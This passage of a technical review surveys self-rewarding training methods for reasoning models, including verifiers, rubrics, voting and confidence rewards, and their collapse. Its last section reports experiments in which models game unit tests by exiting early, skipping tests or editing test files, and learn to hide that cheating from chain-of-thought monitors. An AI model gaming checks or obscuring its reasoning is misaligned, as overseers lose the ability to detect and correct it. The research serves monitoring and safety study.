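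At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for matching the mathematicians' scores, so it could give a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that didn't exist. To address this, they had experts score a sample of the verifier's analyses, trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on those scores, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the gain in quality may not be real, because the verifier had been trained to raise that same score.

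Human labels also played a smaller part as training went on, and in the last two rounds the system labelled new proofs itself. It generated many analyses of each proof and ran further checks to confirm or reject every reported flaw. If enough analyses giving the lowest score passed these checks, the proof got that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the proof got the full score of 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures. A flawed proof would get full marks and become training data if every analysis missed its mistakes. The verifier and the policy also shared weights at the start of each round, which makes them more likely to miss the same mistakes.

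Human mathematicians graded the final results. They judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These scores required a large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

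The self-grades were also useful in a smaller test. The policy made 32 attempts at each problem from the Olympiad's 2024 shortlist, and the attempt it rated highest was much better than average, according to the verifier. But Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the self-grading term, so it isn't clear how much that term contributed. The reward also covers only the proof and assessment in the final response, not the thinking before it.

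### Letting the policy write the criteria

In RLCER, Sheng and colleagues had a policy propose rubrics for its own reasoning. The same weights serve in two roles. As the reasoner, the policy solves a problem. As the "rubricator", it reads the problem and one of its solutions, then writes 5 to 15 criteria. Good features are worth up to 5 points and flaws up to minus 5.

One example task is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 whose digits are four consecutive numbers in any order. The correct answer is 149, but the policy answered 131. The rubricator's rubric allotted 3 points for ruling out whole sets of digits early and deducted 2 for listing cases by hand. It also allotted 3 points for a hierarchical structure with features such as bullet points, which a policy can add to any solution without reasoning better.

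The verifier that checks each rollout against the criteria is a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to grade from a stronger one made by the Chinese company ByteDance. It stays frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can't make it more lenient. Let $v_k$ be 1 if the reasoning meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_k$ be the points. The reasoner's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \text{norm}\left(\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{valid}} v_k s_k\right)$$

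where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and norm rescales the sum to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with perfect reasoning marks therefore gets 0 and a right answer with none gets 1, so a right answer always wins.

A criterion is valid if it passes the correlation filter described earlier, with a threshold of 0.2, over eight rollouts of the problem. The rubricator's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting. This rewards criteria that predict success rather than ones that are easy to meet. The rubricator's prompt also requires criteria under which the solution it has just read would score below the midpoint. Sheng and colleagues added this instruction because the stronger model they used to produce examples had listed only merits the solution already had.

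The table compares RLCER with training on the outcome reward alone, for Qwen3 models of two sizes.

| Test | 4B, outcome only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, outcome only | 8B, RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38% | 29.38% | 34.79% | 37.50% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21% | 30.63% | 32.50% | 33.33% |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53% | 81.88% | 84.53% | 86.41% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.16% | 44.91% | 46.56% | 48.77% |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75% | 40.19% | 42.94% | 45.00% |
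| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50% | 31.63% | 38.31% | 36.50% |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88% | 41.81% | 48.81% | 50.25% |

RLCER's average gain is 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. The result on any single test is weak evidence. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.71 points is less than one problem. On the 100-question medical test, RLCER raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points but lowered the larger model's by 1.8. RLCER scored higher in 11 of the 14 comparisons, which suggests a real but small benefit, although all 14 come from the same few training runs.

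In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained the reasoner on the criteria alone. Its accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 still rose. When they replaced the reasoning marks with random numbers, accuracy didn't improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. The criteria must therefore have carried useful information, but some of it came from the correct answers, which RLCER still used to decide which criteria were valid. So RLCER needs an answer key, though it doesn't need human marks on reasoning.

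### How much the filter lets through

A correlation over eight rollouts is weak evidence. Suppose four of the eight are right, and the reasoning in four of the eight has some feature unrelated to being right, such as bullet points. The four rollouts with bullet points can fall among the eight in 70 equally likely ways, and the correlation depends on how many of those four are right.

| Right answers among the four with bullet points | Correlation | Ways out of 70 | Valid? |
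|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | −0.5 | 16 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | No |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

So the useless criterion passes in 17 of 70 cases (24%). With ten unrelated criteria, two or three would typically pass.

These errors don't cancel out over many problems. If bullet points happen to accompany right answers, the criterion passes and training rewards them, but if they accompany wrong answers, the criterion fails and isn't used. A policy whose rubricator kept proposing bullet points as a criterion would therefore learn to use them, even though they never help.

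Using 16 rollouts would not fix this by itself. If half are correct and half contain bullet points, a correlation of 0.25 is now possible and passes the test, so the useless criterion is accepted 31% of the time. Also raising the threshold to 0.4 would reduce this to 6.6%.

Sheng and colleagues' results show that the filter captured more than chance. The average correlation between meeting a criterion and answering correctly rose during training, which wouldn't happen if the rubricator only proposed unrelated features. When they stopped rewarding the rubricator for valid criteria, the correlation stayed flat and the reasoner's marks rose as it learned to meet the criteria. With that reward, the marks fell because the criteria kept getting harder.

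However, the published rule seems backwards for penalties. The verifier counts a penalty criterion as met when the flaw is present. A genuine flaw should accompany wrong answers, so its correlation with correctness would be negative. Taken literally, the rule would drop that penalty and keep only penalties for supposed flaws that accompany right answers. The training code may handle this differently from the formulas.

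The filter also can't work when all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong, because there is no correlation to measure. This protects the policy in the groups where a biased grader would do the most harm, but it also prevents RLCER from ranking failed attempts at a hard problem.

The criteria concern planning, checking, clarity and focus. Sheng and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the rewarded reasoning still faithfully reflected how the policy reached its answers. A criterion can pass the filter if it describes what successful reasoning looks like, whether or not the policy reasoned that way.

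### Rewriting the reasoning

*Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy rewrite its reasoning instead of grading it. For each problem, the policy writes four rollouts. If any of them is wrong, it writes four more and training continues as usual. If all four are right, the policy rewrites their reasoning to be better organized, more coherent and more accurate, and answers again from the rewritten text. Rewritten rollouts that still reach the right answer get a reward of 1, and the originals get 0.

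The method therefore applies only where an outcome reward would probably have given every rollout the same score. The policy can't give itself a high grade, because it doesn't grade anything. But the trainer treats the rewritten reasoning as better and checks only that the answer is still right. On problems the policy nearly always solves, even a poor rewrite would usually pass this check.

On average across four benchmarks, the rewriting method shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 46% and raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 78.8%, while ordinary outcome training left accuracy at 78.2%. For Qwen3-1.7B, rewriting lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 66.2%. A DeepSeek model judged the reasoning for repetition, disorder, gaps and needless detail, and the 8B model's score rose from 72.1 to 79.3 out of 100. However, language-model judges also tend to favour polished writing even when the reasoning is no better.

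Yao and colleagues argue that messy reasoning is harder for people to interpret and oversee. Their method trains the policy not to write false starts and abandoned ideas in the first place, but these can look like clutter and still be part of how the policy reaches its answer. Their judge scored only how well the resulting text read.

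## Training experiments that reward agreement or confidence

A trainer can also reward a policy without any explicit grading, even by the policy itself, by computing the reward from statistics of the rollouts, such as how often their answers agree or the policy's confidence in the words it generated. In experiments, these rewards often raise accuracy at first about as fast as rewards based on an answer key. In long runs on many problems, accuracy then falls while the reward keeps rising.

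### Three rewards that need no judge

Under majority voting, the most common answer serves as the label, and a rollout $y$ earns 1 for matching it:

$$r(y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}(y) = \text{most common answer}]$$

Unlike a vote, self-certainty also scores the reasoning. It is the entire reward in Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. For a rollout $o$ with $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

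$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\left(|V|\,p_{ij}\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability the policy gave to token $j$ at position $i$. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how firmly the policy rules out tokens it was never going to write. A made-up vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect.

| The policy's probabilities at one position | Self-certainty |
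|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |
| 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 2.42 |
| 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 3.80 |

With four possible tokens, a policy that splits nearly all its probability evenly between two of them can score higher than one that puts 97% on a single token. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the policy strongly favors one token.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) score a rollout by how its reasoning moves towards a final answer. Their method, CoVo, splits the rollout into $T$ steps and, before each step, measures how probable each of the sampled final answers would be if the policy had to answer at that point. On maths and general-knowledge questions, they found that a correct rollout's final answer usually becomes the most probable one early and stays so, while in incorrect rollouts the most probable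 answer keeps changing for longer.

Consistency, $c$, is the share of these points at which the rollout's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility, $v$, is the position of the last point at which another answer led, counted from zero and divided by $T$. If another answer leads at the first two of five points and the rollout's own answer leads at the other three, $c$ is 0.6 and $v$ is 0.2. CoVo then gives all $G$ rollouts with the same final answer the same reward:

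$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i\,(\cos v_i,\ \sin v_i) \right\rVert$$

Volatility has little effect in this formula. For a single rollout, the length of the vector is $c$ whatever the value of $v$. In a larger group, volatility matters only if it differs between rollouts, and because $v$ is always below 1, it can lower the reward by at most about 12%. CoVo therefore mostly rewards consistency, with an added "curiosity" bonus for less predictable steps, meant to keep the rollouts varied.

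Rewarding consistency could favour reasoning that plays no part in reaching the answer, and accuracy scores wouldn't reveal this. A policy that settles on an answer first and then writes a justification gets a perfect consistency score, while one that starts with a wrong idea and corrects itself scores lower.

Voting scores only answers, but it is the best-studied of these rewards because it allows the cleanest comparison with a reward based on true answers. The two rewards differ only on problems where the most common answer is wrong, so researchers can train the same policy once with each and attribute any difference in results to the wrong labels.

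### Early gains, and why some of them mean little

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 rollouts per problem. They used three training sets and tested the model on separate competition problems. With each set, the model's best accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. On two of the sets, its best accuracy roughly equalled that of a model trained on true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers.

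Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems to compare several rewards. They used four tests, two in maths (GSM8K and MATH500) and two in programming.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
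| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than the other rewards on maths but clearly better on programming, which wasn't part of the training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues credit this to rewarding the whole rollout and not just its result. CoVo also came close to ordinary training, reaching 51.2% on MATH with Llama-3.2-3B, against 51.8% for GRPO with true answers.

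These gains are hard to interpret because Qwen models can improve even when the reward is random. Gupta and Joshi cite *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on true answers. Llama models gained little or got worse. Another study in their survey, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model correctly reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Some of the gain from voting may therefore come from drawing out what the model had memorised, which almost any reward might do.

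The starting model matters in other ways too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models learned general skills from self-generated rewards in maths and science, but Llama models didn't. A small Llama model succeeded only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't help. The best predictor of success was what they call reasoning faithfulness, which refers to whether the written steps logically support the answer, not whether they are honest.

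### A wrong label with mostly right rewards

Suppose a policy generates 16 rollouts on a hard problem. Two give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks the wrong label, but those 13 rollouts still get a reward of 0, as they should, so 13 of the 16 rewards (81%) are correct.

The same thing happens in real training. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025), an early study of training on votes. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels chosen by vote were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

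However, this success depends on which rollouts get positive advantages, not on a high share of correct rewards. In the example, a grader that failed every rollout would be right about 15 of the 16, but the policy would learn nothing from it. With the vote as the reward, the two rollouts that share the winning wrong answer each get a GRPO advantage of +2.65. The correct rollout gets −0.38, the same as the scattered errors, so the vote reinforces a mistake on this problem.

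*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each update adds up the contributions of every problem in a batch and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels are dangerous when they push the weights in the same direction.

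If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel. Their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the relative error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, to a first approximation.

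To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues applied different rewards to the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B. They estimated how closely the average update from each reward would align with the update from true answers. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward's update points away from the true-answer update. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

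| Reward | Wrong rewards | Alignment with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Length of the response | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. It made as many mistakes as random flipping, but made the same kind of mistake on every problem. Self-certainty has a milder version of this fault, since it favours confident wording everywhere. Adjusted for length, self-certainty's alignment was 0.97 here but 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

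Although each update went in the right direction, training on majority votes didn't lead to the same final policy as training on true answers. After 20 updates of Qwen3-4B, training on votes had raised the accuracy of a single attempt at MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true answers. But the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on votes, and 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by a vote.

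### How the collapse happens

Twenty updates is a very short run. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the vote reward jumped. By then, the policy was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

Giving the same answer to every question maximizes the reward, because every rollout then matches the majority vote. This collapse also destroys the chain of thought as a record that people can read. Voting doesn't reward the policy for hiding anything in its reasoning, but once a stock answer gets the maximum reward, voting doesn't reward intelligible reasoning either.

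Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could exploit a voting reward by answering "0" to every maths problem, and present CoVo as an alternative that scores the reasoning. But answering "0" every time also earns the highest possible consistency under CoVo, so only the curiosity bonus could discourage it. If all the rollouts answer 0, no other answer can lead at any point, so $c$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.

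He et al. call the underlying process sharpening, in which training makes the answer the policy already gives most often even more probable. They proved that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the policy converges to giving only that answer, whether or not it is correct. In a test on one problem with 1,024 rollouts per step, the most common answer's share grew from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50.

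They also trained a policy separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Training corrected the policy's preferred answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the policy more confident in the answer it already preferred.

With a large training set, all five self-rewards they compared first raised accuracy and then lowered it, but they failed in different ways.

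| Reward | What happened in long training | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually | Neither directly rewards short or repetitive text |
| Probability of the whole rollout | Responses became very short | Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1 |
| Two rewards for low average uncertainty | Responses became repetitive | Repeated text is easy to predict |

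Careful tuning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Runs with the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing. Runs collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem, even though more rollouts should make a vote more reliable. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Larger models also tended to collapse sooner than smaller ones from the same family.

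Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' voting runs, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the vote reward kept rising. The share can fall like this even if the labels get no worse. In the 16-rollout example, most of the correct rewards were zeros given to wrong answers other than the popular one. As the policy converges on one answer, these other errors disappear, and if all 16 rollouts gave the popular wrong answer, every reward would be wrong. Once every group is unanimous, the share of correct rewards equals the share of correct labels. With *TTRL*'s starting figures, the share of correct rewards would drop from 92% to 37% with no change in the labels.

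Average accuracy can hide the early stages of this damage. A 2026 study of test-time training on votes, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, tracked individual problems across three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, but their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose because they became more reliable on the problems they could still solve.

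### Why many problems collapse together

He and colleagues' most puzzling finding is that training collapsed on large training sets but not on small ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a voting reward for 600 steps per run, on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Even when they picked 32 problems on which the vote was almost always wrong, training did not collapse and the policy still improved on other tests.

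Sharpening on each problem separately can't explain why a policy would end up giving the same answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the policy's log-odds in favour of the first answer to problem $i$:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, and $v$ is a bias that all the problems share, such as a preference for a certain number or format. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the bias affects each answer. With $N$ problems and learning rate $\eta$, training on votes changes the log-odds at the rate

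$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

With three rollouts per problem, the average push from the vote is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all problems.

The first term is ordinary sharpening. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared bias. If half the problems lean each way, their contributions cancel. But a small accidental tilt towards one answer will grow as long as $p$ is between about 21% and 79% for most problems. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the tilt has more time to grow and can eventually flip the answers that lean the other way.

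In simulations, the collapse began when

$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F_{\text{start}}} \approx 2.6$$

where $F_{\max}$, about 0.096, is the strongest push a vote can give and $F_{\text{start}}$ is the push at the start of training. Suppose the policy begins 62% sure of its favourite answer to each problem and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The threshold is then about 500 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers it to about 125, while starting 75% sure raises it to about 10,000. A policy that starts more than 79% sure never collapses in this model, which fits the finding that less confident starting models fare worse.

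Ding also tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that the direction causes the collapse, but the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than predicting a collapse every time.

Ding agrees with Wilson and colleagues that errors with a shared direction are the danger, but their work suggests different choices of training data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because they expect errors to accumulate when a policy keeps returning to the same ones. Yet the stable runs on 32 problems returned to each one 600 times. They probably stayed stable because the policy soon became unanimous on all 32, and a group with tied rewards produces no update, as in the earlier example of tied answers. With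 thousands of problems, the policy is always undecided on some, so the updates continue.

The early success of voting is compatible with its later collapse if, as in Ding's account, a small shared error grows. Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared error at any single step, but over nine consecutive steps the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### Remedies, with and without outside evidence

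The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat et al. suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. Another option is to train only on a small set of problems. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of a competition test, without their answers, and accuracy rose on that test and on another one without collapsing. This suits a developer who wants a model to do better on particular problems, but it doesn't offer a way to keep improving the model.

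He and colleagues also used the collapse as a diagnostic, recording the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. They found that models that took longer to reach this step gained more when later trained on true answers. They say the test needs no answer key, but their own definition requires one to determine which rewards are correct.

Other remedies add a little outside evidence. Gupta and Joshi collect the main results:

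- *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtained true labels for 20% of the training problems. This prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when it chose them at random.
- *JURY-RL* (2026) required a formal proof of the most common answer, checked by the proof checker Lean. Across nine benchmarks, one of its models averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers, and the other two also roughly matched such training.
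- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave extra votes to rollouts that an external tool had approved. Only 25% to 39% of the approved rollouts were correct, but the method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the rollouts that the tool rejected made results worse.

The result with random labels fits the idea of a shared error. Labels on problems where the vote was already right change nothing, so a developer needs to label the problems where the vote is likely to be wrong. One weakness of the proof checker is that a program must first translate the answer into formal language. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of *JURY-RL*'s pipeline at 84.5%, so it still approves some wrong answers. Lean also can't check answers to most questions outside mathematics and programming.

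*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to solve the problem without outside evidence. It blames noisy rewards, rewards that depend too closely on the policy's own predictions, and a tendency to over-reward wrong answers more than it under-rewards right ones. Its method, RLER, estimates rewards with several models, shifts between all-or-nothing and graded rewards, and selects training examples by how much the models disagree. The paper reports more stable training and better reasoning. Using several models should cancel out errors peculiar to one of them, but language models often make the same mistakes, and an ensemble would still reward those.

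Ding tested a bonus for varied answers across a batch. In the simplified model, a large enough bonus stopped the policy from drifting towards a single answer, but the transformer's policy drifted in another shared direction and accuracy still fell. Gupta and Joshi find the same limit in other methods that use no outside signal. These methods delay collapse but can't correct an answer that most rollouts get wrong.

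## Training experiments on whether rewarded reasoning stays honest

To measure whether a model's reasoning is honest, researchers give it tasks with a known way to cheat and independently record which rollouts cheated. They then calculate a monitor's recall, which is the share of those rollouts it catches by reading the reasoning. If recall collapses while the cheating continues, the reasoning has become obfuscated. Accuracy scores can't detect this change, because a policy gets the same answers whether or not it writes about its shortcuts.

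### A monitor that worked until it entered the reward

The best-known experiment of this kind is the one behind OpenAI's report on its cheating coding model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published the full account in March 2025 as *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

The researchers first monitored a real training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to change a code repository so that all its unit tests (small automatic checks) passed. During training it found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both tricks leave recognisable text in the code, so a simple search could later identify the rollouts that used them. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model given a short prompt.

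| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Giving the monitor access to the reasoning cut the share of cheating it missed from 40% to 5%. Precision, the share of flags that the text search confirmed, understates the monitor's accuracy because the monitor also flagged kinds of cheating that the search didn't cover. The monitor flagged the test-skipping trick before OpenAI's staff noticed it.

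In this run the monitor had no direct influence on the reward. To see what would happen if it did, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model could edit the test files, although the prompt forbade it. They counted a rollout as cheating if its code passed every test but failed at least one after the original tests were restored. When only the tests determined the reward, cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, the model's reasoning revealed the cheating so clearly that a monitor reading nothing else caught almost every case.

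In a second run, a rollout earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. Early in training, this produced more genuine solutions than the first run and no more cheating. Later, the policy still solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first run's policy, but it cheated at a substantial rate and the monitor caught almost none of it. The reasoning looked like ordinary planning and gave no sign that the policy was about to cheat.

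Suppose that before training, 60 of 100 rollouts cheat and the monitor flags 57 of them. After training, 30 of 100 cheat and the monitor flags one. Cheating has halved, but flags have fallen by 98%, so a developer with no other measure of cheating would think the problem was almost solved.

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter the first policy's attempts, drawing up to 32 per task until one passed. This kept accepted cheating low throughout training, whereas with the policy trained against the monitor, it began to climb about a quarter of the way through. Like the step graders, the monitor did less harm when used for selection than when used as a reward. But from midway through training, the first policy often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

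Concealment was easy in this experiment because the monitor couldn't see the policy's actions and editing a test takes hardly any planning. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheating to be harder to hide, because the policy may need to work it out in writing. They also expect this obstacle to weaken as models improve. In principle, a developer could stop training before the concealment starts, but finding that point requires an independent measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues had one only because they built the tasks to provide it.

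### Rewards that never read the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that training can obfuscate a model's reasoning in two ways even when monitors score only the output.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the output. The policy gets a task reward $T$ and a penalty $P$, which is negative when the output mentions something unwanted and zero otherwise. A basic policy-gradient method moves the weights in the direction

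$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z \mid x) \;+\; (T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x,z)\right]$$

The first term changes how likely the policy is to write that reasoning, and the second changes how likely it is to write that output after the reasoning. The penalty appears in the first term even though no grader looked at the reasoning. Reasoning that mentions a cheat tends to lead to an output that mentions the cheat, so training discourages both.

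For example, suppose two rollouts both take their answer from a hint in the question. The first mentions the hint in its reasoning and its output, and the second never mentions it. Both get a task reward of 1, but the first also gets a penalty. Because the task rewards are equal, GRPO gives the first rollout an advantage of −1 and the second +1, however small the penalty is, so training favours reasoning that doesn't mention the hint.

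In the other route, which Korbak and colleagues had warned of, training on the output also affects the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

Each route has its own remedy. "Reward targeting" deletes the penalty from the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T\,\nabla\log\pi(z \mid x) \;+\; (T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x,z)\right]$$

In the example, both pieces of reasoning would then have an advantage of zero. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so training the output model can't change the weights that produce the reasoning. Neither remedy alone blocks both routes.

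The researchers tested them in three settings, averaging ten runs of each condition.

| Task | What the output penalty discouraged | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle whose answer the policy can find only by reading the checking program (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning that program | Fewer mentions, though the policy still took the answer from it | Mentions returned and the reward stayed high |
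| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded form disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Questions with a hint that gives the answer (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the policy still used the hint | Mentions returned but the reward fell almost to zero |

The remedies worked well in two of the three settings. On the hint questions, either remedy alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning, though it again lowered reward somewhat. The factoring result is different in kind because the penalty changed how the policy worked without making it hide anything. The discouraged behaviour was writing the expanded form, so its absence from the reasoning means the policy had stopped doing it.

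These are small models on artificial tasks, and an earlier study of the same effect drew objections on those grounds. That study, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen3-4B on a puzzle it could pass only by cheating, while a language model judge penalised outputs that talked about the cheat. The reasoning also came to mention the cheat less often. When the same judge scored the reasoning as a test, its average penalty fell from about 0.32 to 0.13.

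Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, that the task made cheating compulsory, and that the reward was close to being designed to cause obfuscation. He added that the pass rate had fallen by 11 points, which might mean that such rewards aren't worth using. Lukemarks accepted these caveats but said the word penalties had worked on the first attempt. In a run four times as long, the penalty on the reasoning dropped to 0.05 and the pass rate rose to 87%, against an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. This is only one run, but it suggests the loss in performance was temporary. Tomek Korbak expected the effect to shrink in larger models with more reasoning training, which neither study tested.

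*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers, without any penalty, can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, though longer contexts may reduce the gain and very hard problems produce almost none.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built three tasks with a flawed answer checker in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, and the opposite happened in two of them. In one, which used difficult maths problems from BigMath, the checker accepted any negative number as correct, and the prompt hinted at this. A policy trained only to satisfy the checker, with no pressure from a monitor, learned to write sensible working with correct intermediate steps and then give a negative answer. This is plausibly because the cheat required no reasoning, so nothing in the reward kept the reasoning connected to the answer.

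### Sorting rewards before training starts

Some reasoning rewards seem harmless, such as DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language, which still lets a policy describe a planned cheat. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict which rewards are dangerous. They distinguish the text of a chain of thought from the computation that the policy carries out by writing it. A reasoning reward acts on the text, while an output reward acts on the computation, because the policy has to do whatever work produces a good output. The danger arises when text that earns a high reasoning reward can't describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

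In one of their test tasks, a model must follow a series of coin flips and report the coin's final state. The length penalty in the table comes from their experiments, and the other two rewards illustrate the definitions.

| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example in the coin task | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well forces the policy to do work that improves its output | A reward for stating the coin's correct side after every flip | Improves |
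| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the work truthfully | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| In conflict | No text that scores well can describe the work | A length penalty that drives the policy to ambiguous abbreviations | Falls |

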